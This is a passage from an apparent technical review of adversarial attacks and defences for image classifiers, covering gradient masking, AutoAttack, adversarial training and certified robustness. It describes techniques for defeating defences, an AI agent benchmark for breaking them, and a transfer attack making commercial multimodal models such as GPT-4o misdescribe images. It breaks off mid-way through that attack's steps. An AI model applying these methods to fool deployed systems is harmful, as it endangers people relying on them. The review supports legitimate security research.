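Papernot's team thought that defensive distillation made the network smoother, and found that it could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. Carlini and Wagner traced the tiny gradients to the size of the network's raw scores. Because the softmax divides every score by 100 during training, the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. In their own networks, the absolute values of an image's raw scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it.

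Suppose there are two labels, and the correct one leads by 5 after the division by 100. The wrong label then has a probability of about 0.7 per cent. With T back at 1, the lead is 500 and the wrong label's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. An ordinary 32-bit number can't hold anything that small, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

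Dividing the scores by 100 again before the softmax restores the gradient, and Carlini and Wagner found that the old L-BFGS search then worked. Their own attack, which uses the raw scores, succeeded on 100 per cent of images. They concluded that distillation added "almost no value". That slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the average L∞ change for a random target rose from 3.3 to 5.9 brightness levels, though this is still within the standard budget of 8.

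In the original experiments on MNIST, raising the distillation temperature T from 1 to 5 reduced the attack's success rate from 91 per cent to 24 per cent, and raising it to 100 reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner saw a similar fall when they repeated that attack. But with their own L2 attack, the temperature had no effect on the average distance to an adversarial example, so raising it had weakened the old attack without making the network more robust.

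They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, pushing the wrong label's score well above the others, and the examples transferred to the distilled network. They couldn't explain why FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the division by 100.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer helps an attacker find nearby adversarial examples. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguished three forms of gradient masking: shattered gradients, stochastic (random) gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

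Distillation produces vanishing gradients. They can also arise when a defence runs a long optimisation on every image before classifying it. An attacker has to trace the gradient back through every step, and it can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

Shattered gradients come from operations with no useful slope, such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 17, which leaves 16 possible values. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 changes nothing, because both round to 102, so the gradient is zero. Raising it from 110 to 111 moves the rounded value from 102 to 119, but the gradient at 110 is also zero, so the attacker can't use it to find this jump. Attackers get round this by applying the rounding when they calculate the network's output and ignoring it when they calculate the gradient. Rounding never moves a value far, so the approximation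 is usually close enough. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation.

Defences that add random noise to the image or resize it differently each time produce random gradients, so the gradient for one draw may be a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Averaging 100 independent draws cuts the random part of the gradient to a tenth of its size.

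Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training.

Gradient masking often shows in the test results. If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the gradients are probably misleading. It is also suspicious if one large step works better than many small ones, or if random noise causes errors that PGD missed. The 2019 guide by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues adds the checks on budget size described earlier. A defence that passes all these checks may still be masking its gradients.

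By 2020 most defenders knew that defences could fail against adapted attacks, and many tested their work with adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues still defeated thirteen recent defences that had been tested this way. Croce and colleagues argued from this for standardised testing, because even a careful adaptive evaluation could miss a working attack. Designing a good evaluation takes skill and time, and people who propose a defence have little to gain from beating it.

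### What AutoAttack can and can't settle

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, removes much of the tester's discretion. Its four attacks, in order, are:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary training loss.
2. The same attack with a loss based on the gaps between raw scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change this loss, so the trick behind defensive distillation wouldn't stop it.
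3. A targeted attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that works.
4. Square Attack, a black-box search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack doesn't require anyone to choose a step size, and the RobustBench team runs it independently of the people who built the model. Croce and colleagues report that, for almost all the models they tested, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than in the original papers.

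A fixed test suits only some defences. RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation for each image. These correspond roughly to the three forms of gradient masking, and Croce and colleagues say that no standard test is known to work well on them. AutoAttack also raises a warning when its result looks unreliable. On one model that met all the rules, Square Attack still lowered the measured robust accuracy by more than 10 per cent after the white-box attacks had finished. For such models, RobustBench accepts adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy measured.

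Another idea is to watch the path that PGD takes, hoping that a smooth, steady climb in loss shows something about the model. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded such paths for small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. Two of the networks had adversarial training, with L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Under an attack with a budget of 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35 and 68.24 per cent respectively. Yet their average loss curves were nearly alike, and the final values differed by only 0.052.

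That comparison is less striking than it sounds, because Durgule recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had similar robust accuracies of 73 and 75 per cent. It does show that the curves at one budget give little warning of a collapse at a larger one.

The direction of the gradient was no better as a guide. At the start of the attack, gradients in the less robust network pointed in much the same direction from one step to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.20 in the more robust network. Unsteady gradients can be a symptom of masking, and Durgule ran neither AutoAttack nor a black-box attack, so masking could account for part of the 68 per cent. The number of steps before an image failed separated the networks best, but this measure is close to robust accuracy, which counts the images that never fail.

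### Ensemble everything everywhere

In a recent example, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robust accuracy of about 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. These results were comparable with the best on the leaderboard at the time, although the defence used no adversarial training. With light adversarial training, the reported figures rose to 78 and 51 per cent.

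The defence gives the network several copies of the picture at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it slightly and alters its contrast and colour. It also takes a prediction from each of several layers of the network, because when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, earlier layers often still predict dog.

A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that one layer's high confidence can't dominate the result. It then subtracts from each class the highest score that any layer gives it. Finally, it takes a middling score for each class (the third highest in the released code) instead of the average, so an attacker can't succeed by fooling one layer badly.

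Fort and Lakshminarayanan were also confident because, when they attacked the model, the changes often looked like the target class to a person. They proposed that a model will be robust if people can usually recognise the target class in its adversarial perturbations.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the official code and attacked it again. They first looked for masking by plotting the loss around an image. The plot was full of spikes, which mostly disappeared when they switched off the randomness. They also tested the original evaluation's attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60 per cent of the time.

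Their main step was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, attack that easier model, and then use the resulting images against the original model. If CrossMax had provided true robustness, those images should have failed to fool it. The table gives the remaining accuracy as they improved the attack, with the budget fixed at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
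| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + further tuning, including a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Even ordinary PGD, given enough steps, beat AutoAttack. RobustBench wouldn't have relied on AutoAttack for a model with random components. Zhang and colleagues report success rates on CIFAR-100 of 52 per cent for AutoAttack and more than 85 per cent for their own attack. Those figures include images that the model gets wrong without any attack. Excluding them gives roughly 25 and 79 per cent. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives about 30 and 88 per cent.

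The tests used only 100 images from each collection, so the final accuracies could be several points off, but sampling error can't explain a drop of 50 points. For CIFAR-10, the drop should be measured from 62 per cent, because the larger or longer-trained models behind the higher claims were not public. The perturbations did sometimes look like the target class even though accuracy fell, so recognisable changes are poor evidence of robustness. ME-Net, an earlier defence, had also produced interpretable perturbations and performed poorly under adaptive attack.

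Fort found that the first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that let the attack exceed the budget by a factor of ten. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. An attack normally can't make a model look weaker than it is unless it breaks the rules, as this one did. Zhang's team now save the altered images and use a separate program to check them against the originals.

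### AI agents as attackers

Zhang and colleagues needed no new techniques, and they describe breaking a defence as mostly a matter of applying known ones rigorously. That makes the task well suited to automation. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can do it alone. The model receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

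*AutoAdvExBench* has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course. The preprint appeared in March 2025, and the conference version, published that July, added stronger results.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
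| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Defences often survived only because their code was hard to run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published implementations working in the required form and obtained gradients for 22 of them. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No model in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the library doesn't have. The agents also lacked the central skill of an adaptive attacker, and never found the fix when a defence had masked its gradients.

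These scores come from models released by mid-2025 and are probably well below what agents can do at the end of 2026. The project's online log of attacks, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised white-box attacks against language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing methods. If agents become as good at attacking image defences, a designer could use them to run a strong adaptive test before publication. In the preprint, an attempt cost between 51 cents and $3.74 per defence.

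### Which defences do researchers re-examine?

According to the preprint, later analysis had shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective. These defences are not a random sample, because a defence whose code doesn't run may never face an independent attack, whether or not it works. The benchmark team found 211 sufficiently different defence papers with public code, but could reproduce only 46 after a few hours' work on each.

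Attackers also choose which defences to test, and failed attacks are less likely to be published, so the share of re-examined defences that were broken can't serve as an estimate for the rest. The same researchers point out that breaking one defence earns little academic credit, so attack papers tend to present a weakness that defeats many at once (ten in 2017, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022). Attackers therefore tend to pick defences that share a known flaw. Surprisingly high claims also attract their attention, and such claims are more likely than most to be wrong.

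This problem affects the ICLR 2018 study less, because it took its defences from a single conference instead of picking those that looked weak. Its result of seven out of nine is therefore better evidence of how common masking was in 2018 than thirteen out of thirteen is for 2020, because Tramèr's team chose their cases to illustrate particular lessons.

Croce and colleagues note that researchers routinely try new L∞ attacks on two public adversarially trained models, one of them by Mądry's team. These may be the most frequently attacked defences of all, yet they have kept much of their measured robustness, so the survival of adversarial training can't be explained by which defences researchers chose to attack. Zhang and colleagues write that other defences without a mathematical guarantee "all end up broken without exception". That record is a good reason to distrust the next defence that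 adds noise, rounding or a voting rule to an ordinary network. It doesn't prove that every such defence must fail, because each attack is evidence only about the model it beat.

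## How often do attacks succeed against the defences that have held up?

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, known white-box attacks succeed on about a fifth of the images that the best-defended networks first classify correctly. Against an ordinarily trained network, the rate is 100 per cent. Nearly all of this improvement comes from adversarial training, which offers no guarantee against a stronger attack. Certified defences offer one, but only for smaller perturbations or with a much larger loss of accuracy.

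### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights, θ, that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is training. For CIFAR-10, one training step went like this:

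1. Take a batch of training images, keep the weights fixed, and attack each image with seven steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.
2. Calculate the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
3. Take the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.

Each step of adversarial training changes the model's weights, so the next batch needs new attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary training step.

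Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the best perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly, because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments. But because PGD can miss the worst perturbation, training reduces an underestimate of the worst-case loss, and a better attack may still succeed.

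In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a version of adversarial training that needs less computation. They trained a maxout network on the average of its ordinary loss and its loss on FGSM examples. On MNIST digits, with a budget of 0.25, its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, and its error rate on unaltered digits fell from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. When an attack succeeded, the network's average confidence in its wrong answer was still 81.4 per cent.

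These figures measure resistance to the one-step attack the network was trained on. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks had no resistance to PGD and did poorly on unaltered images. FGSM produces a narrow set of perturbations, and a network can overfit to them while remaining vulnerable to others within the budget. With a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, and one-step training is then reasonable.

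Network size also mattered. The smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training, but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. A wide CIFAR-10 network had 95.2 per cent clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3 per cent, and its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 45.8 per cent.

Years of stronger attacks have lowered that last figure by less than two points, to the 44.04 per cent that RobustBench lists for the public version of the model. By contrast, one careful re-evaluation lowered the figure for "Ensemble everything everywhere" by about 50 points.

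### Success rates on the leaderboards

In April 2026, a large WideResNet from Bartoldson and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, dated June 2026, still ranks it first. The top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard dates from 2023. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher robust accuracy on both datasets, but neither leaderboard lists its models. For ImageNet, the highest figure in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 defended models, is for a network with an added component called MeanSparse.

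The last column is the success rate among images first classified correctly, calculated from the two accuracies.

| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 21.7% |
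| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | Wu and colleagues | 97.00% | 86.06% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% | 46.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse network | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% |

Wu and colleagues' transformers classify more images correctly than the leading models, both with and without an attack. Attacks on them still have slightly higher success rates, because their clean accuracy rose by more than their robust accuracy.

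All these rates are minimums, but some are firmer than others. A newer attack, MALT, lowered the CIFAR-100 leader's robust accuracy from 42.67 to 42.66 per cent, which is one image in 10,000. The ImageNet figure is probably too high. MeanSparse modifies a finished network by removing small variations in its internal values, and RobustBench shows what happened when attackers adapted to it on three other networks:

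| Network with MeanSparse added | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack | Same network without MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

In each case the apparent gain disappeared, and the measured accuracy ended up slightly below the original network's. If the ImageNet network lost the same two or three points, attacks on it would succeed about 24 or 25 per cent of the time.

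### Where the gains came from

The next table gives the best CIFAR-10 entry from each year that improved on the years before.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate | Additional training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% | None |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 33.6% | Extra photographs |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 27.7% | Extra photographs |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 27.8% | Extra photographs |
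| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 23.8% | 50 million generated |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% | 300 million generated |

The success rate fell by 16 points in the first year and by only 12 over the next five years. RobustBench's April 2026 list had no entry from 2025 or 2026 near the top.

Much of the progress came from more training images. The best entry without additional images has only 58.09 per cent robust accuracy. The networks also grew, but Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the images by training one transformer design on different sets of them. Trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, the transformer had 77.16 per cent clean accuracy and 56.85 per cent accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When a diffusion model generated nine-tenths of the training images, both figures rose by about 17 points, to 94.40 and 73.77 per cent.

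### What more computing would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial training on a large enough scale would solve CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that would remain even if both were infinite. Both B and E also depended on how closely the generated images resembled real ones.

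With a perfect image generator, the fitted curve levels off at about 90 per cent robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. The study's record model used just over 10²¹, so gaining the remaining 16 points would take about a billion times as much computing.

An extrapolation across nine powers of ten can easily be wrong, and this one assumes that the training method and network design stay the same, though better methods can change the curve. According to the fitted formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, beat it by about one point. The estimate is a good argument against simply scaling up current methods, but it doesn't limit what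 other methods could achieve.

### Attacked images that people misread

Another possible explanation for the predicted ceiling is that some of the attacked images no longer match their labels. Under AutoAttack, the record model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, labelled those images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid.

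Most of the invalid images showed nothing recognisable, but in 39 per cent of them the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, a horse might look like a different animal after changes of no more than eight brightness levels. As in Gaziv's experiments, this happens mainly with perturbations made against robust networks.

If the raters had labelled all the remaining images correctly, the average person would have scored 90.46 per cent on the full set, close to the ceiling predicted by the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues take this agreement as support for both estimates. The agreement may be partly luck, since there were only three raters, all of whom worked on the project. The score also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network, not the people.

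Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. The effect on the success rate is less certain, because the model got 632 of the 2,629 images wrong even without an attack, and the published counts don't include how many of those were invalid. Depending on that number, the success rate on valid images is between 15 and 21 per cent. Even at the lower figure, the best listed model misclassifies over a thousand images that people can still recognise.

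### Outside the trained budget

A robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent applies only to changes of up to 8/255 per value, and an attacker can make larger ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit network against changes of up to 0.3 and found that its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit. The accuracy of Durgule's clothing classifier also collapsed at twice the limit used in its training.

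Changing the norm can have the same effect. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single pixel value by about 16 times the maximum used in training a network at 8/255. The digit network kept good accuracy under L2 attacks, even with perturbations large enough that they might confuse a person, but the researchers tested this only with PGD.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a broader experiment by Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 defended models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. This is less alarming if the strongest attacks changed the images a lot, since a large enough change defeats any classifier. But the result does show that a high score against one kind of perturbation doesn't establish general robustness.

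Adversarial training can still help with image changes that aren't designed to cause errors. Mouton's team found that it nearly doubled accuracy on blurred, noisy and compressed tissue images. RobustBench tests such common corruptions separately, using the CIFAR-10-C dataset.

### Lost accuracy on ordinary images

Papers on defences usually report a model's clean accuracy without saying how accurate it would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel compared the two for the 186 models on RobustBench. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

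| Test | Compared with the same or a similar design | Compared with the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −7.6 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | −17.5 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

The middle column is the better measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, although Bunzel had to use a related design, not an exact match, as the comparison for about half of the models. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points. The last column also includes differences in network design and training data, but it matters to anyone choosing a model because the best ordinary model is one of the options.

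These averages include results going back to 2018, so they overstate how much accuracy on unaltered images defences now lose on CIFAR-10. The leading defended model scores 93.68 per cent, about two points below ordinary WideResNets. But the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model scores 99.5 per cent, so the leading defended model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

Whether the defence is worth the lower accuracy on unattacked images depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share p of all images comes from a white-box attacker who always fools an undefended model. The CIFAR-10 leader then gets more images right than the ordinarily trained WideResNet on the same leaderboard once p exceeds 1.5 per cent. It beats the 99.5 per cent model only once p exceeds 7.3 per cent. Below the relevant threshold, the defence causes more errors than it prevents, though a successful attack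 may do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

Combining two networks recovers some of the lost clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, third on the CIFAR-100 list, mixes the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate but less robust one. Its clean accuracy of 83.08 per cent is nearly eight points above the leader's, and its robust accuracy of 41.80 per cent is less than one point below the leader's.

### Certificates from a noisy vote

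Adversarial training does not rule out a better attack. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed how to rule one out for a given image, starting from any classifier. Their method makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the classifier on every copy, and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common class gets a share p_A of the votes, and the runner-up gets p_B. No perturbation with an L2 length below

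R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1 these points are 1.28 and −1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

The proof rests on how little an attacker can shift the vote. Adding a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of δ. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 27.7, so a shift of 0.64 leaves the old and new clouds largely overlapping. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a shift. It is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, and even there the winner keeps a share of

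Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.5 is one standard deviation of the noise. It lowers 1.28 to 0.28, which leaves the winner with 61 per cent of the votes. A perturbation of length 0.64 lowers the value to zero, which makes the vote a tie. The argument holds for any classifier. The radius is also the largest that can be proved from the vote shares alone, because for any longer perturbation some classifier with the same shares would change its answer.

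An L2 certificate also covers L∞ attacks, but only small ones. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, an L2 radius of 0.64 covers changes of up to 0.64/√3,072, or about 3/255, per value. On an ImageNet photograph, the same radius covers less than half a brightness level per value. Certifying the standard 8/255 on CIFAR-10 this way would require a radius of 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 the winning class would need 99.975 per cent of the votes. This conversion looks weak, but *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits it with state-of-the-art certified robustness in the L∞ norm.

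More noise allows larger certificates but makes the image harder to classify. On ImageNet in 2019, the version with noise of σ = 0.25 had 67 per cent clean accuracy, and 49 per cent of images had a correct answer certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44 per cent, and 12 per cent of images had a correct answer certified to a radius of 3.

The method is also slow, because nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly. A program has to estimate them from many noisy copies of the image and allow for sampling error. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that the true share is at least 99.3 per cent, which gives a radius of 1.23 with σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies got the same label, the radius would rise only to 1.91.

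### Certificates from a limited slope

A second family of certified defences builds the guarantee into the network. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If a network's raw scores have a known constant L in the L2 norm, and the top score exceeds the next highest by M, no perturbation shorter than M/(L√2) can change the label. Certifying an image this way takes one run of the network and no sampling.

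Nearly every network without attention layers has a Lipschitz constant L, but it is usually unknown and far too large to be useful. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but moving the image a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. The scores of a network with L = 1 changed so slowly that its certified radius was 0.24.

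To keep L at 1, designers make sure no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. For example, multiplying by an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the activations and leaves all distances unchanged. Training then has to produce large margins, since a network with L = 1 and tiny margins would have valid certificates that cover only perturbations too small to matter.

For years this approach worked only with small networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended it to two billion weights by keeping the matrices orthogonal during training and replacing convolutions with shifts of the activations across the image. The table compares its best results with Cohen's smoothing results from 2019. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the highest success rate that any attack within the radius, known or unknown, could have on images classified correctly before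 the attack.

| Method and test | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 12% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% | 26% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 40% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 28% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 45% |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 27% |
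| Smoothing, ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 35% |

On ImageNet, smoothing from 2019 still certifies more images at a radius of 1 than LipNeXt, the 2026 network. LipNeXt is faster, and its guarantee has no statistical error.

Certified accuracy remains far below accuracy measured under attack. The CIFAR-10 transformer of Wu and colleagues kept 86.06 per cent accuracy under attack at an L2 budget of 0.5, while LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8 per cent at the smaller radius of 0.42. These radii are also small compared with the perturbations allowed on the leaderboards, whose L∞ budgets permit L2 lengths of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 6.1 on ImageNet.

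Generated training images help here too, raising the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt network with 256 million weights from 43.3 to 54.9 per cent at a radius of 0.42. The gains may be hard to sustain, since Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points. They also know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, because ordinary attention layers have no Lipschitz constant. The design with the highest measured robustness on CIFAR-10 is a transformer, so this method can't yet certify it well.

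One older network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy close to its accuracy under attack, so the success rate of the best possible attack can be estimated precisely. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 32.24 per cent and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64 per cent. Its clean accuracy is 44.73 per cent, so the best possible attack succeeds on between 27.0 and 27.9 per cent of the images the network classifies correctly. This is the narrowest range of any model in this section, but the network misclassifies more than half of all unaltered images.

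### What a certificate rules out

A certificate for an image rules out every successful attack within the stated radius and norm, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by someone who knows all the weights. With smoothing, a certificate has a small chance of being false because of unlucky sampling. Certificates don't cover larger perturbations, including rotations and stickers that change the image by more than the radius.

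A certificate also guarantees only that a network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently labels a cat as a dog, it can have a valid certificate that it will label every nearby picture as a dog too. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only certified answers that are correct. Researchers can check this on a labelled test set, but a user with a new photograph can't.

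The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program that issues certificates rounds its numbers and may contain mistakes. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found flaws that an attacker could exploit in the code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, yet the researchers found adversarial examples within that distance. A common shortcut, which uses repeated multiplication to estimate how much a layer can stretch its input, carries a similar risk. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early underestimates L and reports radii that are too large.

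## How often do attacks succeed without access to the model, or through a camera?

Attackers who can't see a model's weights have fooled some commercial models on more than 90% of images. They needed larger changes to the images than white-box attackers do, and an attack that fools one model on most images may fail on nearly all of them with another. Attacks through a camera face further obstacles, and nearly every attack failed in the broadest test on commercial cars.

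### Substitute models and repeated queries

A transfer attack targets one model with adversarial examples made for a substitute model whose weights are public. Its success rate depends heavily on the pair of models, as it did with the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested models that match photographs with captions. Its attack changes one word of the caption and alters the photograph within an L∞ budget of 2/255. It succeeds if the model no longer ranks a correct caption first. Examples made for ALBEF succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time on ALBEF and 52.5 per cent on a version of CLIP. Examples made for that version of CLIP succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time on it but only 22.0 per cent on ALBEF.

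Success depends on the attack's goal and budget as much as on the models. The success rate falls from 52.5 to 17.6 per cent if the attack has to push the correct captions out of the top ten. Raising the image budget to 16/255 increases those rates to 72.2 and 41.7 per cent respectively. The changed word also accounts for part of the success. An older attack that changed only a word succeeded 29.2 per cent of the time on CLIP, compared with 8.3 per cent for PGD on the photograph alone.

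The alternative is to query the target model repeatedly. If it returns probabilities, the attacker can change the image slightly in a random direction and see whether the wanted label becomes more probable. Averaging many of these trials gives an estimate of the gradient, which an attack like PGD can follow. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets the wanted label and move it gradually towards the original, keeping only the steps that preserve the label.

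Attacks that query the model can take many queries, whether they see its probabilities or only its top label. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, changing each pixel by at most about 13 brightness levels. They succeeded on 99 per cent of images when they could see the probabilities, with a median of roughly 12,000 queries per image. When they could see only the top label, the median rose above two million. A company can block an account that sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, but a transfer attack may need to send only one.

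### Making GPT-4.5 describe a different picture

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported success rates of 95 per cent on GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and 94 per cent on o1, all commercial models from OpenAI. Their transfer attack, M-Attack, alters one photograph so that the model describes another, chosen in advance. It repeats these steps 300 times:

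1. Cut a random crop, at least half the picture, from the altered photograph and enlarge it to full size.
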